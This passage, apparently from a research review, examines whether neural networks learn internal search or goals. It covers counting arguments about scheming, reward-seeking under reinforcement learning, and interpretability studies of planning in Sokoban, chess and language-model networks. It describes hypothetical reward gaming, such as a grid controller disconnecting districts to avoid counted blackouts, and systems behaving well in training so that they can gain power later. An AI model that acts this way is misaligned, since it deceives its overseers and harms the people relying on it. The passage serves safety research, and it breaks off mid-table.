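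Millidge thinks the architecture of current networks makes it hard for training to produce an optimiser. One pass through the layers takes the same number of steps for every input, whereas search usually needs to loop and branch. Nobody knows how much machinery a search requires, and a wide network can examine several options in parallel, which works for short horizons. With 20 possible switches at each step, looking one step ahead means comparing 20 options, but looking ten steps ahead means comparing about ten trillion sequences.

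The account of large language models as giant tables of shallow circuits, from section 2, takes this limit further. Its author estimates that one matrix multiplication in GPT-3 takes 13 or 14 sequential steps, because 12,288 products have to be added in pairs. With several such operations per layer and about a hundred layers, a pass takes several thousand steps, however hard the question is. The model would then use features it can detect quickly to choose among a huge stock of short procedures. The author thinks this fits the way language models often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to build a new one.

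Language models do run many passes, since each token (a word or part of a word) they write becomes input to the next pass. The author considers this a narrow channel, at around ten bits per token. Commenters replied that it isn't the only channel. Later passes also read the internal states of earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, and those states hold far more than ten bits.

The commenters are right about the amount of information, but attention doesn't lengthen the chain of reasoning. It carries information only from lower layers to higher ones, so any chain that bypasses the written text runs out of layers after about a hundred steps. The model has to write something down to start again from the bottom layer. A model that reasons at length in text can do this thousands of times, which removes much of the obstacle, though it remains for a load forecaster that answers in a single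 pass.

### Does the number of possible networks matter?

Some writers argue, without proposing a mechanism, that training will probably produce a goal the designers didn't intend, because many different goals would lead a system to perform well in training and only a few of them are intended. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming discusses a version of this counting argument about AI systems that behave well in training so that they can gain power later.

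In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody of the counting argument. Networks trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers learn to add, but counting suggests that they will fail on new problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers almost everywhere else.

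Training could also reach solutions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data while doing no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right. Training evidently does not pick at random from all the functions that fit.

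One reply to the parody is that researchers spent years developing methods that avoid overfitting, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. A weakness that matters more here is that the addition network was tested on new problems of the same kind as its training problems. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would both pass such a test if every door were red, so good performance on new examples from the training distribution is little evidence of which kind of network the training has produced.

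Counting settings of the weights can be more informative than counting functions, because some functions correspond to vastly more settings than others. The "volume hypothesis" is that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) introduces a way to estimate the volume of this space around a trained network in which behaviour stays similar. The volume shrinks as a language model trains, as one would expect if the model is becoming more complex.

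The amount of training data seems to affect whether volume predicts what gradient descent finds. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied small image classifiers in which every weight was either 1 or −1. They estimated how many of the possible networks had each combination of training and test accuracy, using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Networks from gradient-based training generally had higher test accuracy than randomly chosen networks that fit the same data, but the gap tended to shrink as the training set grew.

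So we can learn almost nothing about which network training will find from the number of possible goals, though we might learn something from the volume of weight settings. Nobody has measured that volume for goal-seeking networks. Pakman and colleagues also regard volume as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions, which returns us to Hubinger and colleagues' question of whether a search is simpler than a collection of shortcuts.

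Belrose and Pope doubt that training favours a general search engine that could be given any goal, because such an engine must keep information irrelevant to its current goal and can't specialise. They also doubt that an objective inside a network would govern its behaviour in the way people fear. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the plan with the lowest risk. With enough plans to choose from, they expect it to pick one that exploits a flaw in the scoring, perhaps telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. Although this system isn't plotting to avoid lawsuits, a patient who needs surgery would be no better off, and a search that exploits a bad score can do great harm in a high-stakes domain.

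### Tasks full of obstacles

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a system that reliably finishes long real-world tasks must keep returning to its target. Such tasks are full of surprises, and a system that set off in a new direction after each one would rarely finish. A system that keeps returning to its target "wants" the outcome in Soares's purely behavioural sense, which means that it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

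Soares admits that this is almost a tautology. His "wanting" is very close to Flint's definition of optimisation, and succeeding at a long task despite obstacles is an instance of it. His second claim, that the target need not be the one the designers trained for, has more content. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control.

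The argument barely applies to the forecaster, because nothing intervenes between its forecast and its score, and in offline training a bad forecast doesn't make the next one harder. The outcome-trained network does face obstacles, because power lines trip while it is working, and blackouts hours later also affect its reward. To do well, it has to keep returning the grid to a safe state.

Even then, the argument shows only that the network steers. It could do so by having a good habit for every common state of the grid, without comparing plans, and Soares makes no claim about what happens inside it. The network may also steer in only one domain, like a chess program that "wants" checkmate in his sense but does nothing to stop you from switching off the computer.

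The shallow-circuits account notes that by early 2026 language models could do things its author would once have expected only from ruthless optimisers, yet they did not seem ruthless. This is evidence against a strong reading of Soares, in which competence at long tasks brings relentless pursuit of some goal in every situation. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that such competence involves wanting, in his sense, during the task. A coding model that works around one error after another until its program runs wants something in that sense, if only until the task ends.

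### What each kind of training rewards

The training signal matters at least as much as the length of the task. The three grid networks could respond very differently to more training even if they had the same architecture.

| Version | What training rewards | What stronger training does |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Matching the load that consumers actually drew | Brings its forecasts closer to the true odds |
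| Imitator | Choosing the switch that the expert chose | Copies the expert more exactly, mistakes included |
| Outcome-trained | Avoiding minutes of blackout in the simulator | Finds whatever avoids more of them, including methods no expert would use |

Suppose the experts choose the better of two switches 90 per cent of the time, and the data can't be used to predict their mistakes. A perfect imitator would recommend the worse switch 10 per cent of the time. Outcome-based training would reduce that figure towards zero, which is why engineers like it. But suppose the simulator doesn't count a district as blacked out when the controller disconnects it on purpose. Outcome-based training would then also teach the network to disconnect districts, which the imitator would learn only if the experts did it.

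Millidge concludes that if the training data make dangerous actions very unlikely, an amortised system that models the data more accurately should be safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalises wrongly. This argument is strongest for the forecaster and the imitator. It is weaker for outcome-based training, where the network's own trials generate the data, so there is no fixed record of acceptable behaviour for it to match.

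The signals also differ in how much they specify. In a discussion that 张雅琦 reported in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), Millidge pointed out that a language model learning by imitation must match every token of an example, including many that don't matter. In reinforcement learning, the reward may depend only on whether the final answer is right. The model can then use any method that reaches that answer, and a lucky or dishonest method earns the same reward as a sound one.

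### Which strategies spread

Researchers have begun to describe this process with equations from evolutionary biology. When reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded outputs more common, the traits those outputs share become more common too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated policy. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait correlated with high quality still spread, and one correlated with poor quality declined. A trait that no output displayed could not spread or decline.

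In the simplest version, the replicator equation, the logarithm of a behaviour's odds changes at each step in proportion to its advantage in reward. Suppose a behaviour starts in one output in a thousand and its log-odds rise by 0.01 per step. It will reach half of all outputs after about 690 steps. A behaviour that starts a thousand times rarer, at one in a million, will take about 1,380 steps, only twice as long, provided it appears at all.

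Equations of this kind have had some success on real models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fitting the learning constant on a single run, then using measurements made before reinforcement learning began to predict reward gains across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The same approach predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

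In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, the most general framework so far. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they verified it on different models and training pipelines. One trait that concerns safety researchers is reward-seeking, which Meinke defines in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) as actively reasoning about what would get a high reward and then acting on the answer. A model can do this without cheating, for example by writing honest code only because it expects a grader to catch anything else.

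*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If 10,000 practice runs are divided equally among ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets at most 1,000 runs of practice, while a strategy that transfers perfectly can get all 10,000. With 1,000 environments, each local trick gets at most ten runs, but the general strategy can still get 10,000. The formula from Hubinger and colleagues has the same division by N, which here is the number of environments. In the toy model, a general strategy that starts out rarer than the local tricks can still overtake them if training is varied enough.

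The result depends on how well the general strategy transfers and how much reward it earns. The model also assumes that learning local skills does not improve reward-seeking, which its author considers unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises across environments, but nobody would call it reward-seeking. Another argued that if reward-seeking only works in combination with local skill, training could just improve the skill without adding reasoning about reward. Varied training environments therefore favour general methods, but only some of those methods involve a goal.

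Evidence from language models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking over the course of training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the same kind of test on the open model Olmo 3. Neither result isolates the effect of training variety, so the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* needs a more direct test.

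A grid controller has no concept of a grader, so its general strategy would more likely be to predict how power will flow and compare possible switching actions. Engineers could train it on a single grid, but that favours shortcuts that may fail as soon as the grid changes. Training on thousands of simulated grids should make the controller more robust, but it also creates the conditions in which Hubinger and colleagues would expect an internal search to develop.

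## Have networks without a built-in planner learned to plan?

The best-understood candidate for an internal optimiser is a network that plays a puzzle game. Its design dates from 2019, earlier than Hubinger and colleagues thought an internal optimiser was likely to appear, and researchers needed about six years to work out how it chooses its moves.

### A puzzle that punishes haste

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, and one stuck box can make the level unsolvable.

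This makes Sokoban a good test of planning. A player who always pushes the nearest box onto the nearest target may block the only route for another box. The game is also PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the problem's size. In Christiano's terms, each level is high-stakes on a small scale, since one bad push can lose it.

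Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban using only rewards. It gained points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level, and lost a little with every step. It had no built-in model of the game, such as a rule for what a push does, and no built-in routine for trying out moves before making them.

The design, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board and updates them using the numbers on that square and its neighbours. The most-studied version runs through its three layers three times before each move, for nine updates in sequence. It also carries the numbers over to the next move. The design therefore has the loops and memory that, according to the arguments in section 3, make it easier for a network to learn to search.

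Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new layouts, learn from fairly few examples and do better with more time. After a billion steps of training, their DRC network solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. A large ResNet, a type of network used in image recognition, solved 96 per cent, and three networks with a planning method's structure built in solved between 56 and 84 per cent. When trained on only 10,000 levels, the DRC did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones, while a smaller version did 33.5 points worse. If the network were memorising levels, one would expect the larger version to have the bigger gap.

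In the most suggestive test, Guez and colleagues gave the network extra time by freezing the player for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The network received the same picture at each of these steps. Its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5 per cent, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. A network with a fixed reaction to each picture would not have improved either.

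Still, a designed search solved more of the hardest levels when given much more time. A deeper version of the network solved 80 per cent of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 per cent in 10 hours.

### Reading the plan off the network

These tests don't rule out that many clever habits together look like planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines the inside of a DRC network. Under the paper's definition, a planner must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

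The researchers first guessed what a Sokoban plan would contain. For each square, it might record whether the player will later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. The five possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. To test the guess, they trained linear probes. A probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for a square, computes a weighted sum of them for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest sum. With only 160 adjustable values, a probe is far too simple to solve the puzzle itself.

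The probes predicted future pushes much better than similar probes that received only the picture of the board. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's plan to see whether its behaviour changed too. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and checked that the network normally took the short one. Then they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random patterns of the same size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent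 of cases, respectively. In the first layer, the intervention on box routes succeeded in only 56.2 per cent of cases.

The plans also explain the gain from extra time. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the network ran through its three layers fifteen more times, and the plan became a better prediction of the player's later actions. Among copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those whose plans the probes could read well also solved more levels when given extra time.

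Their evidence for the second requirement, evaluation, is weaker. In their examples, the network seems to draw a direct route, detect that it is blocked and replace it with a longer one, but they do not show how this happens.

### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in their own DRC network, which could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also noticed that, early in a level, the player would sometimes walk in a small loop without touching a box.

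The network loses 0.1 points per step and gains 10 for finishing the level, so a four-step loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network was using the loops to finish its plan before making a push it could not undo.

Several experiments support this explanation. Plans were worse than usual when a loop began, and improved faster during the loop than at other times. Forcing the player to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with an equally long wait, the player then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. New networks trained with a smaller penalty for waiting than for walking waited more instead of looping. Some loops are probably mistakes, but most seem to give the player time to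 plan. This habit arose without anyone designing it, because a mistake in Sokoban is permanent.

### How the network builds a path

A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explained much of the mechanism. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. Most channels have a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. Researchers can read the plan directly from these path channels, without a probe.

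Suppose a box has to travel two squares down and two squares right to reach its target. The network builds the route roughly as follows:

1. It marks a few likely pushes next to the box and next to the target.
2. Small sets of weights, called kernels, extend these marks by one square at a time. If the box will go right from one square, it will next be on the square to the right, so a kernel extends the path there. Other kernels work backward from the target. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
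3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the path, which erases its last few squares and lets an alternative grow.
4. Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the strongest path wins.

The kernels in the second step contain part of a world model, because they encode how a push changes a box's position. The network learned this from reward alone.

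Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step on a large level where the path from the target ran into a dead end. Normally, negative numbers from the wall erased the blocked stretch of the path and the network found another way. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, similar interventions prevented the erasure in 85 per cent of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 49 per cent in channels for imminent moves. Negative numbers also have other uses in the channels for imminent moves.

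For the fourth step, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes. Both appeared at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. After they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

They also measured how much the network depends on the path channels. At each step, they erased what a channel had carried over from the step before, but let the network recompute it from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Part of that difference could be due to the larger number of path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent.

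Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, largely reproduced the result. All four developed the same kinds of channels and extension kernels, and most of them clearly showed the competition between directions. In the main network, the competition was in place after 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through training.

### Is this an internal optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network is a mesa-optimiser, and that this settles whether mesa-optimisers that act on an environment exist. To meet the definition in section 1, the network would need both a search and an explicitly represented objective.

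The case for search is fairly good. The network holds rival routes for a box and keeps one of them, and the 2025 paper found this comparison in the competition between path channels. Many of the same researchers had concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network does not search. Their earlier probes had not covered that competition and found no value attached to each plan, and the levels that needed more time were not those where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions. Still, nobody has shown that the network compares complete solutions to a level. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain what determines when it leaves one box to move another, and its choices sometimes change when a wall changes shape in a way that shouldn't matter.

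The objective is harder to identify. Positive numbers spread from the targets and negative ones from obstacles, so the strength of a path is a rough score for how good it is. But these numbers are also the plan. No separate part of the network stores the goal, so it could not simply be swapped for another. Wentworth's stricter standard from section 2, which requires a search process that barely interacts with the rest of the system, would exclude this network.

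The score also differs slightly from the reward, which falls with every step, because the strength of a path does not measure its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because shorter paths connect first. To separate a path's length from how soon it connects, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer path, but it chose the shorter one when the longer path had three squares missing instead of two.

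The difference is harmless in Sokoban and would hardly ever show up in ordinary play. But it is a small example of a network learning a criterion that matches its reward in training and departs from it in a situation that training did not produce. Some of the network's ability still carries over to boards larger than those it trained on (see section 6).

### Looking ahead in chess

The first evidence of this kind from a network built to win games rather than for research came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, the method some of the grid controllers in section 1 use, but the researchers switched the search off. The network alone, which processes a position once and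 outputs a probability for each legal move, still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

Engineers train the network to give each move a probability that matches the share of the tree search's simulations, or visits, that went to that move during training games. If 600 of 800 visits go to a knight move, the target for that move is 0.75. In Millidge's terms, the search is a direct optimiser and the network is an amortised copy of its conclusions. The network could, in principle, match the search without searching itself, by recognising patterns on the board.

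To find out, Jenner and colleagues needed positions that a network could not solve by recognising patterns alone. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the strong network solved and a weaker Leela network did not. One of them begins with a knight sacrifice that makes sense only to a player who has considered a later rook move. White gives up the knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and the rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate.

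The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for signs of the rook move in the numbers for h4. They made a small change to the position that affected the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's. Then they copied the numbers for one square from the changed position into the original and measured how much the network's confidence in the right move fell. In layer 10, copying the numbers for the square of the player's *next* move (h4) reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50 per cent into 13 per cent. The most influential of the squares with no special role in the puzzle caused an average drop of 0.55, which would turn 50 per cent into about 37 per cent.

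They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries this information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. The researchers set a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less.

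Finally, a simple probe could predict the player's move after the opponent's next reply from the network's internal activations with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights. These figures apply to difficult positions that the network solves, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position.

This result weakens the argument in section 3 that a fixed number of steps prevents a network from learning to plan. Leela's network makes a single pass with no loops, yet it does some look-ahead within its 15 layers. It learned this by copying, so the result is also relevant to the imitator among the three grid networks. A network that copies an expert's decisions can learn to look ahead if those decisions depend on planning.

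### One line or several

Looking ahead along one line of moves is a weaker ability than search, which involves comparing different lines. Jenner and colleagues tested only the best line in each puzzle, so their results don't show that the network compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to later moves and to alternative lines. He found traces of the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was faint and seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. He then collected 609 puzzles that had two good lines, each given a probability of about one half by the network. Disrupting the numbers for the first move of one line made the network favour the other. Disrupting those for a later move often had the same effect, as one would expect if the network weighs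 where each line leads.

However, the mechanism varies with the type of position. The attention head identified by Jenner and colleagues matters most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and more when the line ends in checkmate. Another head is more active in positions without a checkmate. A general search routine wouldn't need separate parts for such cases. Cruz concedes that he can't tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

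Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke a newer Leela network down into many small, interpretable features and traced which of them contributed to each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel. This is consistent with the network comparing alternatives, but the architecture makes parallel pathways likely anyway, because the network calculates each move's score from the two squares the move connects.

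Lin and colleagues' main example is a position in which White's queen can give checkmate at once. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, less than the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture. They traced this to features that gave too much weight to defence. Any program that searched even one move ahead and acted on the result would have played the checkmate.

### Right answers that the network discards

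Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such failures are common. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which stopping at a middle layer would have given the right move but the final output was wrong. The network solved another 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters.

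Sandmann and colleagues repeated the chess experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found that the network still looked ahead. The later moves of the winning line were present and influenced the output in much the same way as before. But 87 per cent of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter this caution, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

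That figure probably overstates how often a bias towards caution overrode a solution the network had already found. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so almost any intervention that favours them should help. With the same intervention, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. In 63 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first until part-way through the last layer, which is better evidence that the late layers are at fault.

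The training signal does not explain the forgotten puzzles either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on them, the right move received 93 per cent of the visits on average. These positions most likely never came up in training. Caution works well in ordinary games, and the network also played cautiously in these positions, where doing so loses the game.

Section 2 suggested that a network that searches might handle unfamiliar situations better than one that relies on learned habits. Leela's network does both, and in unusual positions habit can override the result of the search. A grid controller might likewise work out the right switching action in an emergency and still recommend the usual one. Someone who found the planning mechanism inside it could easily be too confident about what it would do.

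### Conditions that favoured planning

All of these networks were trained to win, either directly through reward or by copying a search designed to win. None of the experiments involves a pure predictor like the load forecaster. Section 5 covers language models, which start out as predictors.

Chess and Sokoban also suit planning unusually well. The rules never change, the whole board is visible, and a network can practise millions of times. In Sokoban, the network's structure also matches the game, since each push moves a box one square and kernels pass information to neighbouring squares. That match seems to matter a great deal. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with a flat one, the network solved 74 per cent of levels instead of 99. Disconnecting a power line changes flows across a whole power grid at once, so a network could not plan switching actions by passing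 information between neighbours in the same way.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports some evidence of planning in recurrent networks trained by reward to forage in ForageWorld, an open-ended simulated world. The networks returned to places they had visited, explored where they were uncertain, and tracked locations on a fixed map instead of relative to themselves. Researchers usually associate such behaviour with systems that have a built-in world model. But it is clearer evidence of memory and navigation than of comparing plans, and nobody has traced a mechanism in these networks as complete as the one found in Sokoban.

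Finally, the objectives of both networks are limited to their games. The Sokoban network takes a picture of a board and outputs steps, and Leela's network takes a position and outputs moves. Training never rewarded either network for affecting anything outside its game, and nothing in the experiments suggests that their plans extend further. If the outcome-trained grid network learned to plan, its plans would have no such limit, because they would concern real power lines and the people who depend on them.

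## Can a system trained only to predict behave like an optimiser?

A pure predictor is trained only to estimate what comes next, unlike the chess and Sokoban networks in section 4. It could still behave like an optimiser by running an internal optimisation to improve its predictions, by planning the text it is about to write, or by predicting people who have goals. Each case would involve optimising something very different: the accuracy of a forecast, the shape of a text, or anything a person might want.

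### Fitting a model to the context

Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a network can do this by running its own gradient descent as it processes its input.

They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences from simulated systems. In the simplest systems, each observation is a list of numbers, and multiplying it by a fixed matrix and adding a little noise gives the next one. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the network couldn't rely on memorising one and had to estimate it from the observations so far.

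Suppose the observations are single numbers, 1, 2 and 4, and the network must predict the fourth. It could assume that each number is φ times the one before and look for the φ that fits best. The loss on the two steps it has seen is

L(φ) = ½(2 − φ)² + ½(4 − 2φ)².

At φ = 0 the slope is −10, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves φ to 1, which gives a prediction of 4. A second step moves φ to 1.5 and the prediction to 6. With further steps, the prediction approaches the right answer, 8.

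A transformer can take such a step using attention, which gathers information from earlier positions and weights it by how well each position matches the current one. Here, each weight is the current number times an earlier number, and it multiplies the number that followed the earlier one. The result is 0.1 × (4 × 1 × 2 + 4 × 2 × 4) = 4, the same prediction that one step of gradient descent gives.

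The general proof works the same way. An attention layer without the softmax function, which normally rescales the attention weights, can turn the prediction Φ₀s into (Φ₀ − η∇L(Φ₀))s. Here s is the current observation, Φ₀ is the network's initial guess at the matrix, η is the step size and ∇L is the slope of the loss on the context.

This proves only that suitable weights exist. But when von Oswald and colleagues trained a single simplified layer, it ended up with almost exactly those weights, and its error fell with longer contexts as it would under one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks were harder to interpret. They could describe a trained six-layer network almost perfectly with 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200, but they could not match the resulting formula exactly to their theory.

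They therefore also used linear probes, like those in the Sokoban experiments. In theory, the first layer should copy each observation next to the one that follows it, which gives the network pairs to learn from. After training, a probe could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output. Probes for the next observation became more accurate in later layers and with longer contexts, though that might be true of any network that predicts well. Probes also recovered a transformed version of the input that the proposed algorithm needs as an intermediate step, which is a more specific sign that the network uses that algorithm.

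### An optimiser that only wants a good fit

The quantity that this process minimises is prediction error on the context. The past observations are fixed, so all it can change is the network's own temporary estimate. A load forecaster that worked this way might fit a small model to the past week's demand and adapt to the new data centres in the south without retraining. Nothing in the process would favour high demand over low, or a stable grid over a blackout. (Forecasts that influence what they predict complicate this, as section 9 explains.)

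Von Oswald and colleagues call the process a mesa-optimiser because training produced it. It fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition only loosely, because a single step of gradient descent computes a fixed sum without comparing candidates, and the objective appears only in the form of that sum.

The learned process also went slightly wrong on an unfamiliar task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their networks a series of input-answer pairs without retraining them. The networks learned from the pairs, but because they had trained on continuous sequences, they treated every two neighbouring items as an example, including each answer and the unrelated input after it. With ten real examples, that adds nine false ones. Performance briefly got worse before it improved, and it was much better after the researchers trained a separator to put between examples.

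It is far from clear that large language models learn from their prompts in this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that earlier work trained networks specifically to learn from examples and relied on hand-built weights unlike those of real models. The first objection doesn't apply to the networks above, which were trained only to predict the next observation. But Shen and colleagues also tested LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, and found that putting examples in its prompt changed its outputs differently from training it on the same examples by gradient descent.

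A rival explanation is the induction head, a mechanism that researchers have found in language models. It looks for earlier passages that resemble the current one and predicts whatever followed them, without fitting a model. On the simulated systems, this did worse than fitting a model, especially when observations contained many numbers, but it may work better on text, which is full of repetition. Von Oswald and colleagues present their networks as a toy model and say the phenomenon needs more study outside such controlled settings.

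### Planning a rhyme

A model that writes text has more to optimise than a forecaster, because each word it produces affects which words can follow. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a copy that approximates the original using 30 million features, most of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features led to each word. They then tested these explanations by changing the features in the original model.

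In one test, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable, since a comparison is an easy way to end the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

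They also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, a couplet about clouds and raindrops ended "And all the world is wet and green." But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method satisfactorily explains the model's behaviour on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to publish successes.

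Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a commercial assistant, so it was not trained only to predict text. The best evidence that prediction is enough comes from *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including base models, which have not had later training to follow instructions. The researchers took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the models to fill in that word. In every model, the new word belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had already made the rhyme more likely.

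### Does the plan shape the words before it?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. The model must internally represent a future word, and that representation must both cause the model to produce the word and shape the text leading up to it. A model that always writes the same word would pass a test that only checks whether its future words are predictable, even though it plans nothing.

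The simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" next, the model must already represent "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models, the two smallest always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, correctly chose "an" over 80 per cent of the time. Features for the planned word were active before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made the model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them in the cases it had got wrong made it better.

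The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The models usually began the second line with little preparation for its rhyme, then retrieved the rhyme from the first line as they neared the end.

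This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' results, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two versions of the line, whereas Maar and colleagues removed every other clue to the rhyme. If the wording prepared slightly for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues' test would make that much easier to detect.

Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why models might be slow to learn planning from prediction. In ordinary training, a model predicts each word of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still continues from the correct "an" in the text. A model trained by reinforcement on its own writing has to continue from its own mistakes, so outcome-based training may favour planning more strongly.

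### Information that a model holds but does not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could often read the coming rhyme from a model's internal numbers at the line break, and in each family the signal was strongest in the largest model. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced those numbers with numbers from a couplet with a different rhyme, and did the same at the last word of the first line. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the numbers in every layer at once.

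| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
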